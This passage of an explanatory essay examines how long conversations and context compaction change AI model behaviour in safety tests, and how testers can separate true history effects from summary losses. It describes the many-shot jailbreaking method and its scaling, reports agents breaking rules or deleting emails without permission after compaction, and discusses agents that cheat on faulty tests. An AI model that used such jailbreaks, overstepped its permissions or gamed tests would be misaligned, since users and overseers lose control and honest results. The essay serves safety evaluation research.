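# Testing whether a long conversation changes an AI model's behaviour beyond what a summary explains

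## How a language model carries a conversation forward

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code are software that lets a person work with such a model for hours. During that time the model's behaviour can change, so that it may grant a request it refused at the start or stop following a rule it had followed for hours. Many safety tests don't cover conversations this long, because they send one prompt in a new session or shorten the conversation first.

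A long conversation may affect a model only through facts that a decent summary would also contain, such as what the user wants and what has gone wrong so far. If so, a short test using such a summary can replace a long one. But if something else in the long conversation changes the model's behaviour, the model could pass the short test and still misbehave in use. To tell the two cases apart, a tester needs to know exactly what goes into the model each time it replies.

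### One reply at a time

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. The context is the input for a given reply. The history is every earlier message and action in the conversation, whether from the user, the model or a tool, and some of it may be missing from the context.

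Every model has a context window, a hard limit on the number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic, the default limit in Claude Code is 1 million tokens for most current Claude models. The input begins with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the product sends with every request, and the turns follow. Anthropic counts everything from a user's message to the end of the model's response as one turn, including any tool use in between. Researchers often count each message as a turn, so "a 20-turn conversation" can mean different amounts of text.

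The model produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). *T* is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

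The same context can lead to different replies, so a model's behaviour on a request is a range of possible replies, each with a probability. Suppose a model refuses some request with probability 0.9. Someone who makes the request in ten fresh sessions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a single refusal is weak evidence about how the model behaves.

The model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine the scores. Training sets them, and they do not change while people chat with the deployed model. The model therefore retains nothing between replies, and the software has to send it the earlier conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message, and that the output becomes part of later inputs.

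Turn 3 of a conversation can affect turn 40 in only two ways. Either its text, or something derived from it, is still in the context, or the surrounding system stored something, such as a note or an edited file, and later put it back into the context. The model has no separate fatigue or mood that builds up between turns. But its own replies become part of the context, so an early reply that happens by chance to be good or bad becomes fixed input for everything after it.

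Servers keep a key-value cache between replies, but the same weights could recompute everything in it from the same tokens. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and averages their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server can save them instead of recomputing them for each new token. Deleting the cache slows the next reply but doesn't otherwise change it.

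Tirmazi and colleagues mention two exceptions, H2O and StreamingLLM, which drop low-value tokens from the cache so that a long context fits in a fixed amount of memory. A provider that used either method would in effect be running the model on a shortened context, and its customers would have no direct way to tell.

### What a transcript leaves out

The context contains more than the conversation on the screen. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a sample Claude Code session with representative token counts. The user's first request takes 45 tokens, but about 7,850 tokens are already in the context by then. The user sees none of these earlier tokens, which contain the system prompt, project instructions, lists of tools and skills, and notes from earlier sessions. When the model then opens a file, it receives 2,400 tokens of code, while the user sees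 a single line.

Claude saves notes as it works, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The software also inserts messages during a session, for instance when a file changes on disk. A tester who replays a user's transcript without the notes or these messages gives the model a different context than the user's session did.

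Hidden reasoning is harder to study. Current models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they can build on it in later turns if the software sends it back. Anthropic's programming interface (API) returns this reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", so nobody can read it in a transcript. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the company now ties each block to the exact system prompt, tools and messages that came before it, to make it harder for outsiders to train their own models on Claude's reasoning. This applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If a developer changes anything before a block, the API rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks.

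This complicates experiments that edit a recorded conversation. If a tester deletes turn 5 of a 30-turn exchange, every thinking block after that point fails the check, so the new run lacks both the deleted turn and the reasoning from up to 25 later turns. If the behaviour changes, the tester can't tell which loss caused it without another run that keeps turn 5 and removes the same thinking blocks.

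The model can also change partway through a conversation. A router may switch to another model, or the provider's software may hand the conversation to a fallback model after a refusal. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that none of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing model's reasoning. Safety testers often care most about what follows a refusal, but a different model may have produced it if the product uses such a fallback.

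Tools also have state outside the conversation. An agent that deletes a file at turn 10 works in a changed directory from then on, and the same commands give different results in a fresh copy of the original directory. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but not a remote database or a deployed website. A developer's complete log may also differ from the context the model receives. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that clear old tool results or old reasoning on the server before the prompt reaches the model.

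Even at a temperature of zero, where the top-scoring token is always selected, a model can give different replies to the same conversation. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. On a busy server, that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. The tokens' scores therefore differ very slightly from run to run. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is selected, and the replies then diverge. Over many samples, differences this small should hardly change the rates that a safety test measures.

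### What compaction keeps and throws away

When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the product has to shorten it. Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. On models with a 1-million-token window, Claude Code compacts at about 967,000 tokens by default. Users can set the threshold as low as 100,000 tokens or start compaction manually.

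The details are easiest to check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its source code is public. Tirmazi and colleagues found that Codex sends the entire history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary. Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs. Some other tools skip the summary and select what to keep, such as the most recent messages.

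What remains in Claude Code afterwards depends on how each piece of text got into the context. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Explore the context window* adds the reloading of recent files to the rules in the May version:

| In the context before | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| Main project instructions and saved notes | Reloaded from disk |
| Rules for particular files or folders | Gone until the model opens a matching file again |
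| Files the model has read or edited | Up to five reloaded, the most recently modified first; a file over 5,000 tokens returns as a path without its content |
| Skills in use (reusable instruction files) | Reloaded, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total |
| User's messages, model's replies, tool outputs | Summary only |

The summary covers the user's requests, the main technical concepts, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending work. It leaves out full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic also warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in the project file. If a user says "Ask before deleting anything" early in a chat but doesn't add it to that file, the instruction is kept only if the summary includes it.

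Developers who use Anthropic's models through the API can get a similar service. In May 2026 it ran by default at 150,000 input tokens. The default instruction, which Anthropic's *Compaction* gives in full, is to record anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention how hard the user pushed, how often the model refused or what tone the exchange had taken, though a summary might include them. Developers can replace the instruction with their own. By November the company was recommending a newer version of the service that runs on request, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists an option to keep the last few turns word for word.

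OpenAI's API returns an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning and is not meant for people to interpret. Some of the original messages can stay alongside it. A tester can't inspect the item to check whether a fact is missing, and can only observe how the model behaves with it.

Many products keep the full record on disk, so they could write a fresh summary for every question, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary on Claude Fable 5, each question would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents therefore carry the compacted version forward, and the next compaction summarises a text that already contains the last summary. Anything dropped in one round is missing from all later ones. The model also has to write each summary without knowing which details the next question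 will need.

A model's summaries are randomly sampled, like its other output. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the same text and instruction ten times, and the summaries differed in length and content every time. The differences tended to grow with the length of the input. As the input grew from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled in length, falling from 48% of the input to 3%. These models are well behind current commercial ones, and the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a comparison between a full history and a single summary of it partly measures how that summary happened to turn out.

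Compaction can affect safety tests that aren't designed to study it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can compact conversations automatically, and UK AISI's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 90% of the context window. In a long enough test, the later results may come from a model working with a summary of the earlier conversation.

### The part that is still open

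Because its weights are fixed, a model should produce the same range of replies, apart from rounding differences, when it has the same complete context, settings, hidden reasoning and tool state. This should hold whether the conversation took three weeks or a tester loaded it a second ago. Testers call running the model again with all of these inputs unchanged an exact replay. If the replay doesn't reproduce the behaviour, the most likely explanation is that some input is missing or different.

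Replacing a 300,000-token conversation with a 3,000-token summary changes many things at once, even if every important fact survives. The model's refusals and concessions are described rather than quoted, and twenty rounds of pressure become "the user asked repeatedly". The alternating user and model turns become one block of text, and the reasoning behind them is lost. Any of these changes might alter the chance that the model goes along with the next request, or none of them might. Testers need to find out how much the replies to that same request differ between the full history and the summary, and which of the losses causes the difference.

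## What counts as a history effect that a summary misses

Suppose a coding agent has worked with a user for six hours, and the user now asks it to deploy a change without the required review. The session before this request is the history *H*, and a summarizer *C* turns it into a summary, *S* = *C*(*H*). The request is the probe *r*, a fixed message that a tester adds after different histories to compare the replies. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the agent deploys the change and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of *Y* over many replies is the agent's violation rate.

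The residual history effect is the violation rate with the full history minus the rate with the summary:

*E*[*Y* | *H*, *r*] − *E*[*Y* | *S*, *r*]

*E* stands for the average over many sampled replies. The system prompt, tools and settings stay the same in both conditions. Summaries of the same history differ each time one is generated, so the tester should estimate *E*[*Y* | *S*, *r*] from several of them.

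The difference is positive if the model behaves worse after the real conversation than in a short test with the summary, and negative if it behaves worse with the summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reverses the sign because it studies rules that compaction deletes. In that study, seven models never broke a rule while it was in their full context, but broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. With the sign used here, that is a residual history effect of −30 percentage points. A negative effect should concern companies whose products compact conversations, while a positive effect is more of a problem for testers who rely on short tests.

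### When a summary is good enough

Fisher (1922) called a statistic "sufficient" if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the quantity to be estimated. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient for estimating how biased a coin is, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

A summary is sufficient when the model's reply *Y* is independent of the whole conversation *H* given the summary *S* and the probe *r*. Someone who knows the summary and the probe then can't predict the reply any better by also reading the conversation. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a paper on communication between AI systems, uses a condition of the same form and defines sufficiency for a specified prediction target. A summary can therefore be sufficient for predicting whether the agent skips a review but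 useless for predicting whether it leaks a password.

A sufficient summary may still be unable to replace the history in a safety test. Sufficiency depends on what a forecaster could work out from the summary, while the residual history effect depends on what the model does when it reads the summary. For example, "The user asked twenty times" might be all a forecaster needs to predict how a model acts after twenty requests, but the model might react less to that sentence than to the requests themselves. A summary can replace the history in a test only if the model gives each possible reply the same probability after reading the summary as it does after the history. A summary that meets this stricter condition for every history is also sufficient.

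Equal averages are a much weaker result, because opposite differences can cancel out. If the model breaks a rule 20% of the time with the full history and 10% with the summary in one conversation, and the rates are 0% and 10% in another, the average residual history effect is zero, although the summary was wrong about both conversations. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Who Flips?*, where they challenged seven models' correct answers with arguments of one to ten sentences. The average share of answers the models abandoned barely changed, from 48.4% after one sentence to 50.2% after ten, but it rose by 10.5 points for Qwen3.5-4B and fell by 3.8 points for GPT-5.1, though the fall was within the margin of error.

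A match on one probe is also weak evidence about other probes. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) models a system with inputs and outputs as a very large table. Each row is a history *h*, each column is a test *t*, and each cell contains *p*(*t* | *h*), the probability that the test succeeds after that history. For a language model, a column would be a probe together with a particular reply. A summary that fully replaces a history has the same row as that history, but an experiment with one probe compares only a few cells in the two rows. The paper shows that in some systems every column is a weighted sum of the columns for a small set of "core tests". Nobody has such a set for a large language model, so testers have to choose probes by judgement.

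The tests can also be too short to detect a history effect. *Computational Mechanics*, a mathematical paper on prediction, treats two histories as equivalent if each possible future has the same probability after either one. It points out that two histories can give the same probabilities for the next few steps and different ones after that. In the deployment example, the agent might at first refuse equally often with the summary and with the full history, but give in sooner in one case than in the other when the user insists.

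Compaction adds another requirement, since agents write each new summary partly from the previous one. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a paper on decision-making with incomplete information, requires a compressed history to predict both how well the agent will perform and what the next compressed history will be. A summary might let the agent reply correctly to the next message but leave out something that the next summary needs.

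### What each replay removes

A residual history effect doesn't reveal its own cause. Testers can narrow the cause down by sending the same probe after several versions of the conversation:

| What the model receives before the probe | What is missing or different |
|---|---|
| Exact replay | Nothing |
| Whole transcript in one user message | Separate turns and their roles; often the hidden reasoning |
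| User turns only | The model's replies, its tool calls and their results |
| Summary | Exact wording, most repetition, and any facts the summarizer left out |
| Summary with the missing content restored | Exact wording and most repetition |
| No history | Everything except the system prompt and tools |

Putting the transcript into a single user message keeps all the words but removes the chat format's labels showing which turns came from the model. The model's earlier replies become text that the user has pasted in, so the model may treat a promise it made at turn 12 as somebody else's.

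Two experiments suggest that such changes matter. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), Liu, Qian and colleagues tested how well three small Qwen models used software tools when given the same history in both forms. The models scored about 6–8% better when the history came as separate turns. Nikeghbal and colleagues changed only who appeared to have written an argument. Models told that they had written it themselves in an earlier session abandoned their correct answers more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Neither experiment measured safety, and the second attributed the argument to the model with a sentence in the prompt rather than a real model turn. Still, a tester can't assume that a flattened transcript is equivalent to the conversation.

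By keeping only the user turns, the tester can see how much the model's behaviour depends on its own earlier words. But many user messages make no sense without the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) sorts messages by the earlier turns they refer to, and its examples include "The second one is wrong", which refers to a list the model had written. If behaviour changes when the tester deletes the replies, the cause may be that the remaining messages are unclear. The tester should also insert the recorded user turns all at once, because sending them one at a time to a fresh session would make the model write new replies and so create a different conversation.

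To make the restored summary, the tester adds back the relevant facts that the summarizer dropped, in a few plain sentences. In one of Chen's experiments, the model GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when the same summary included it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern for five models, which committed no violations with the full context or with a summary that kept the constraints, but a substantial number when the summary left them out. In these experiments, the missing rule explains the whole difference in violations.

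Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less complete recovery in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an email agent not to act until the user told it to. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and restating the instruction reduced this to 13. It made no such deletions before compaction, but at that stage it had not yet received a message prompting it to continue. Without a run that sends the same message after the full history, nobody can tell whether the deletions in the remaining 13 sessions are due to compaction or to the message.

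A restored summary holds the facts fixed and removes the long conversation that led to them. In causal inference this kind of comparison is a controlled direct effect, which Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines as follows. To learn how *X* affects *Y* other than through an intermediate variable *Z*, the experimenter sets *Z* to a chosen value *z*, changes *X* from *x*₀ to *x*, and measures

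*E*[*Y*(*x*, *z*)] − *E*[*Y*(*x*₀, *z*)]

In a replay, *X* is the form of the context (a long conversation or a short text) and *Z* is the set of facts it contains. The effect of *X* can depend on *z*, the value at which *Z* is held. Pearl gives the example of a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the experimenter withholds aspirin, the drug seems useless. Similarly, a long conversation might affect a model only when the context contains no explicit rule. A tester who includes a rule in every condition would then miss the effect.

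### An invented example

To see how the comparisons work together, return to the agent that must not deploy code without a review. Early in the session it waived the review twice for small fixes, and the summarizer left this out. Suppose the tester measures the following violation rates, all of them invented:

- Full history: 12%
- Whole transcript in one message: 11%
- Summary with the missing content restored: 10%
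- Summary: 3%
- No history: 2%

The history raises the violation rate by 10 points in total, from 2% to 12%. The residual history effect is 12 − 3 = 9 points, so a test that used the summary would miss nearly all of the increase. The other conditions divide the 10 points into steps:

| Step | Rate | Points explained |
|---|---|---|
| Add the summary | 2% → 3% | 1 |
| Restore the two waived reviews | 3% → 10% | 7 |
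| Use the full text instead of a summary | 10% → 11% | 1 |
| Put the text back into separate turns | 11% → 12% | 1 |

Most of the residual effect comes from two facts that the summary left out. The tester could fix the short test by adding one sentence that states them. The remaining two points might come from the exact wording, the repetition or the roles, but the tester would need to sample thousands of replies to distinguish a difference this small from chance.

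If the model had stayed at 3% with the restored summary but still reached 11% with the one-message transcript, adding the waived reviews to the summary would have made no difference to its behaviour. Assuming the tester had restored every relevant fact, something in the transcript's text would be affecting the model in a way that a description of it does not.

The table also divides the 10-point rise from 2% to 12% using one order of steps, and another order could divide it differently. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) warns against subtracting a controlled direct effect from a total effect and calling the remainder the indirect effect, because the direct effect can change with the value at which the experimenter holds *Z*. Here, separate turns add one point when the full text is already present. They might add more if the tester started from the restored summary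 and presented the two waivers as the model's own turns.

Wang and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. They measure how often a model complies with an instruction in three contexts: the full history without the instruction, the summary, and the summary with the instruction added at the end. Their "effective retention" is the summary's gain over the first context, divided by the gain from the summary with the instruction added. A value of 1 means that the model complies as often with the summary alone as when the instruction is added, but this rate may still differ from the rate with the full history. A similar ratio for the invented rates would be (3 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 12.5%. Measured against the full history, the summary reproduces (3 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 10%, of the gain.

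### Four claims that need separate evidence

When people say "the long conversation changed the model," they may mean that the history matters, that its order matters, that an effect persists, or that a summary misses the effect.

History has an effect if the model behaves differently with the conversation than without it. Such effects are easy to show and often harmless. For example, a model that learns at turn 3 that the user is a nurse should answer a question about drug doses differently at turn 30, and any decent summary would mention the user's job.

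Order matters if reordering the same turns changes the model's behaviour. "Delete the folder" followed by "Wait, keep it" should have a different result from the reverse, but a summary can capture that difference by recording the latest instruction. Testing for order effects is difficult because later turns respond to earlier ones, so a shuffled transcript may not make sense. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with records of coding agents. Deleting a constraint from a record didn't produce a history without the constraint, because the agent's later actions had already followed it.

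An effect persists if it is still present after a washout, a run of neutral turns after its cause has ended. Persistence can be appropriate, since standing instructions are supposed to persist. A summary misses an effect if the model behaves differently when given the full history than when given the summary. This difference is the residual history effect. It doesn't have to persist, and could be large on the next reply but gone three turns later.

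None of the first three claims implies the fourth, and a summary can have an effect of its own. In Chen's experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke rules in 37% of runs when nobody had stated them, and in 59% when someone had stated them and a summary then replaced the conversation. Chen attributes the higher rate to the summary dropping the rule but presenting the forbidden task as normal pending work.

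### Raising and lowering the pressure

Hysteresis combines order and persistence. A tester can check for it by raising the pressure on the model in steps and then lowering it through the same steps. Level 0 might be a neutral request, and level 4 a user who insists that their job depends on the answer. At each level the tester sends the probe in a copy of the conversation, so that neither the probe nor the reply affects later turns. Suppose the model breaks the rule 5% of the time at level 2 on the way up and 25% at level 2 on the way down. The behaviour differs at the same pressure, so there is hysteresis. But the conversation is also longer on the way down, so the tester needs a second conversation of the same length with constant pressure to rule out length as the cause.

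*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests models that keep favouring a false answer. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures the area between the falling and recovering curves.

Three simple models show what different kinds of memory would look like. In each, *u* is the pressure in a given turn and *x* is the language model's tendency to break the rule, which represents the combined influence of the text in its context. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to long conversations in which a model alternates between distinct ways of responding, and does not claim that its variables exist inside the model.

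A spring returns to rest when the pressure ends. Each turn, the new tendency is a mixture of the old one and the current pressure:

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*u*, with *a* between 0 and 1

If *a* is 0.5, five neutral turns remove about 97% of the effect. A spring also lags behind changes in level. With one turn at each level from 1 to 4 and back, *x* is 1.25 at level 2 on the way up and about 2.5 on the way down. Both values settle at 2 if the tester stays at level 2 for ten turns each time, so the difference is lag, though it looks like hysteresis.

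An integrator adds up the pressure or evidence so far: *x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* + *u*. Neutral turns leave the total unchanged, and only pressure in the other direction reduces it. In the same sweep, *x* is 3 at level 2 on the way up and 15 on the way down, and staying at level 2 raises it further. Yet the total does not depend on the order of the turns.

A latch switches on at a threshold and stays on. It might switch on when user pressure reaches level 3 and stay on even at level 0, until the user explicitly restates the rule. A language model could act like this if its first concession stays in the context and makes the next one more likely. You can distinguish a latch from an integrator by applying many small pushes, since a hundred turns at level 1 would have a large effect on an integrator and none on this latch.

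In all three models, a very short summary could contain everything a forecaster needs. For the spring, it would give the current value of *x*, which depends mostly on recent pressure. For the integrator, it would give the total, and for the latch, the fact that the AI has already given in. Evidence of hysteresis therefore doesn't show that a summary must fail. A summary for the latch fails if it omits that the AI has given in, or if reading this affects the AI less than the original exchange did.

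### Which summarizer, and how long a summary

A history effect that remains after accounting for the summary may show only that the summary was poor. Chen tested this by having three models write summaries for one another. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, the agents broke rules in 7–13% of runs, whichever model was acting. When DeepSeek or Claude wrote them, the agents broke rules in 33–93% of runs. GLM-5.1 itself broke rules in 53% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries and 7% with its own. A tester who used only one summarizer could have mistaken the effect of summary quality for a property of the agent.

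Summaries also tend to lose more when they are shorter or cover a longer conversation. When Chen cut the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. On one set of agent records, Wang and colleagues found that the best summarizers kept about 90% of the users' constraints from 10,000 tokens of history but far fewer from 100,000 tokens, although the summaries were about equally long. One commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the material and the instructions it received.

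With no limit on length, a summarizer could copy out the whole conversation and miss little. An experiment can therefore show only that summaries of a given length from a given summarizer don't reproduce a behaviour. For the invented example, a proper report would give the agent, the probe, the summarizer, its instructions and the length of the summaries along with the 9 points.

A tester who restores missing details to a summary usually chooses them after seeing where the summary failed, and with enough attempts will find some sentence that brings the violation rate close to the original. That sentence may not be what caused the behaviour in the conversation. The test is fairer if the tester fixes a rule in advance, such as "list every earlier exception the model made", and applies it to conversations they haven't yet examined.

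## Experiments that vary how much history the model sees

A direct way to test whether history affects a model is to send the same probe after different amounts of history. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) instead measures carryover in conversations without setting the amount of history in advance. When testers set the amount, they can attribute a change in behaviour to the added history. But a longer history usually contains more facts, more examples of some behaviour and more of the model's own replies. If all of these increase together, the experiment can't show which one matters.

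### Hundreds of invented exchanges

The best-known experiment of this kind tests a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the context with examples of an assistant answering requests that the model would normally refuse, then added a new request. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. For requests involving things like violence or deception, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the context reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

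The growth followed a power law. For *n* examples,

−*E*[log *P*(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a harmful reply, so a smaller value means the reply is more likely. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate, and *K* is the level it can't fall below.

Suppose the harmful reply is a simple "yes", *K* is 0 and α is 0.5. Quadrupling the number of examples then halves the left side. If the left side is 4 with 16 examples, it is 2 with 64 and 1 with 256, which correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14% and 37%. A tester who sampled ten replies at 16 examples would probably see no harmful ones, although the model was already on the same curve. For this reason, Anil and colleagues also read the probabilities directly from the models, which works even when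 harmful replies are too rare to appear in a sample.

Similar curves describe harmless in-context learning, in which a model learns a task, such as answering quiz questions, from examples in its prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) replicated the many-shot results and found sudden transitions within the first 128 examples. A tester who measures only a short and a very long history could miss where the behaviour changes.

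Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that uses a "faux dialogue". A separate model without harmlessness training wrote all the examples, including the replies attributed to the assistant. The researchers then shuffled the examples, formatted them as a dialogue and sent them to the target model as a single query. The effect therefore depends on the content in the context and doesn't require the model to have taken part in the conversation, as one would expect of a model with fixed weights.

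Anil and colleagues varied the content of the examples and found that those from one narrow topic didn't carry over to another, while more varied examples did. Changing the labels that mark who is speaking moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. They didn't test whether a summary, such as "The assistant has answered 256 requests of this kind", would have the same effect as the examples themselves.

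In most of these tests, adding examples also made the context longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied length and content separately, mostly on open-weight models, and found that length mattered more. Testing whether content changes behaviour therefore requires a control history of the same length without the suspected cause.

### What later models and defences changed

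In the 2024 experiments, training a model to respond safely to the attack raised the starting level of the curve but left its slope almost unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but still worked eventually. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Their training reduced the slope substantially and, on some datasets, eliminated it. This may be because they trained on attacks with up to 65 examples, while Anil and colleagues stopped at ten, but the models and training data also differed.

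Some defences change the model's input without changing the model. When the context contained 205 examples, Anil and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% by putting warnings before and after the prompt. Putting refusal examples at the start reduced it only to 54%.

The position of a single refusal also made a large difference in Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They added one example of a refusal to a 32-example attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded 63.5% of the time without it. The success rate was 58% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The refusal at the end came after the harmful request, so the request was no longer the last thing the model read, and the drop to 4.2% may not be due to order alone. A cleaner test would keep the request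 last and move only the earlier turns.

Without any defence, the same attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two other commercial-scale models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, its success rate still rose with more examples, reaching 11% and 12% respectively at 256 examples. All four models are well behind today's leading ones, which may respond differently.

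Many products also check replies with a separate program. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that screens a model's output as it appears and blocks many attacks of this type. A tester who sees only the final product might miss a history effect that the filter hides.

### Arguments and reading

Ordinary conversations rarely contain hundreds of examples of misconduct. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied debates, persuasion and reading instead. They asked a model a question, gave it one of these tasks, and then asked the question again.

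They define a stated belief as the model's reply *y* to a question *x*, and behaviour as the action *a* it chooses in response to a request. A shift is a change from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), or the equivalent change for *a*, where *c* is the accumulated context and ∅ means no context. "Belief" here means only what the model writes, whether or not it reflects an inner conviction.

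In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a safety question or moral dilemma. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's position over ten rounds, using a set technique such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of political material, and in the research condition it looked for material on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour:

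| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
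| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Some of these changes may be random. A model that picks option A 80% of the time will give different answers to the same question in 32% of pairs of fresh sessions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The main results don't include how often answers change when a model is asked twice with nothing in between, so a shift of 25% is hard to interpret. The larger shifts are more convincing. When the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.

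The behaviour measure is also flawed because it may not reflect the model's views. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and decides whether to admit a traveller with missing documents. Another model counts a refusal as support for stricter immigration controls, although the first model may just be following the entry rules.

Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds of persuasion from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then mostly levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. A short test that only asks for a model's opinion could therefore miss much of the change in its behaviour. But each extra round also added new arguments and another reply from the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

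The reading experiments compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative texts, while with progressive texts a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, which left less room to move that way.

The table doesn't establish that taking part in a debate affects a model more than reading does, because the debates were about safety and ethics and the reading was about politics, so the questions also differed. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have had to give a model the transcript of someone else's debate and then ask it the same questions.

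Geng and colleagues tested whether a shorter text could replace the full texts the model read. For each survey question, they found the most relevant sentences and either masked them or gave the model only those sentences. Masking had no consistent effect, and the extracts didn't produce the same degree of change, so they conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the texts.

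Their figures for Grok 4 and conservative texts only partly support this. The full texts changed 90% of its answers, and masking the 200 most relevant sentences left that at 90%. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90%, and ten sentences changed 77%. Each rate appears to cover only 30 answers (three texts times ten questions), so the gap between 90% and 77% is four answers. A short extract therefore changed about as many answers as the whole text, but it had an advantage over a normal summary because the researchers chose the sentences knowing what the next question would be.

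In the research condition, the context contained mostly short excerpts and summaries. Stated beliefs shifted less than in the reading condition, while behaviour shifted by a similar amount. This could mean that summaries weaken some effects of the source material, but the models also chose their own sources, so the two conditions didn't cover the same content.

### Seeing another agent cheat

Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents cheat this way more often after seeing others do it. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each new session counted as a new agent, as did each round in experiments with several rounds. Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome and predicted results in writing before each experiment.

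Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

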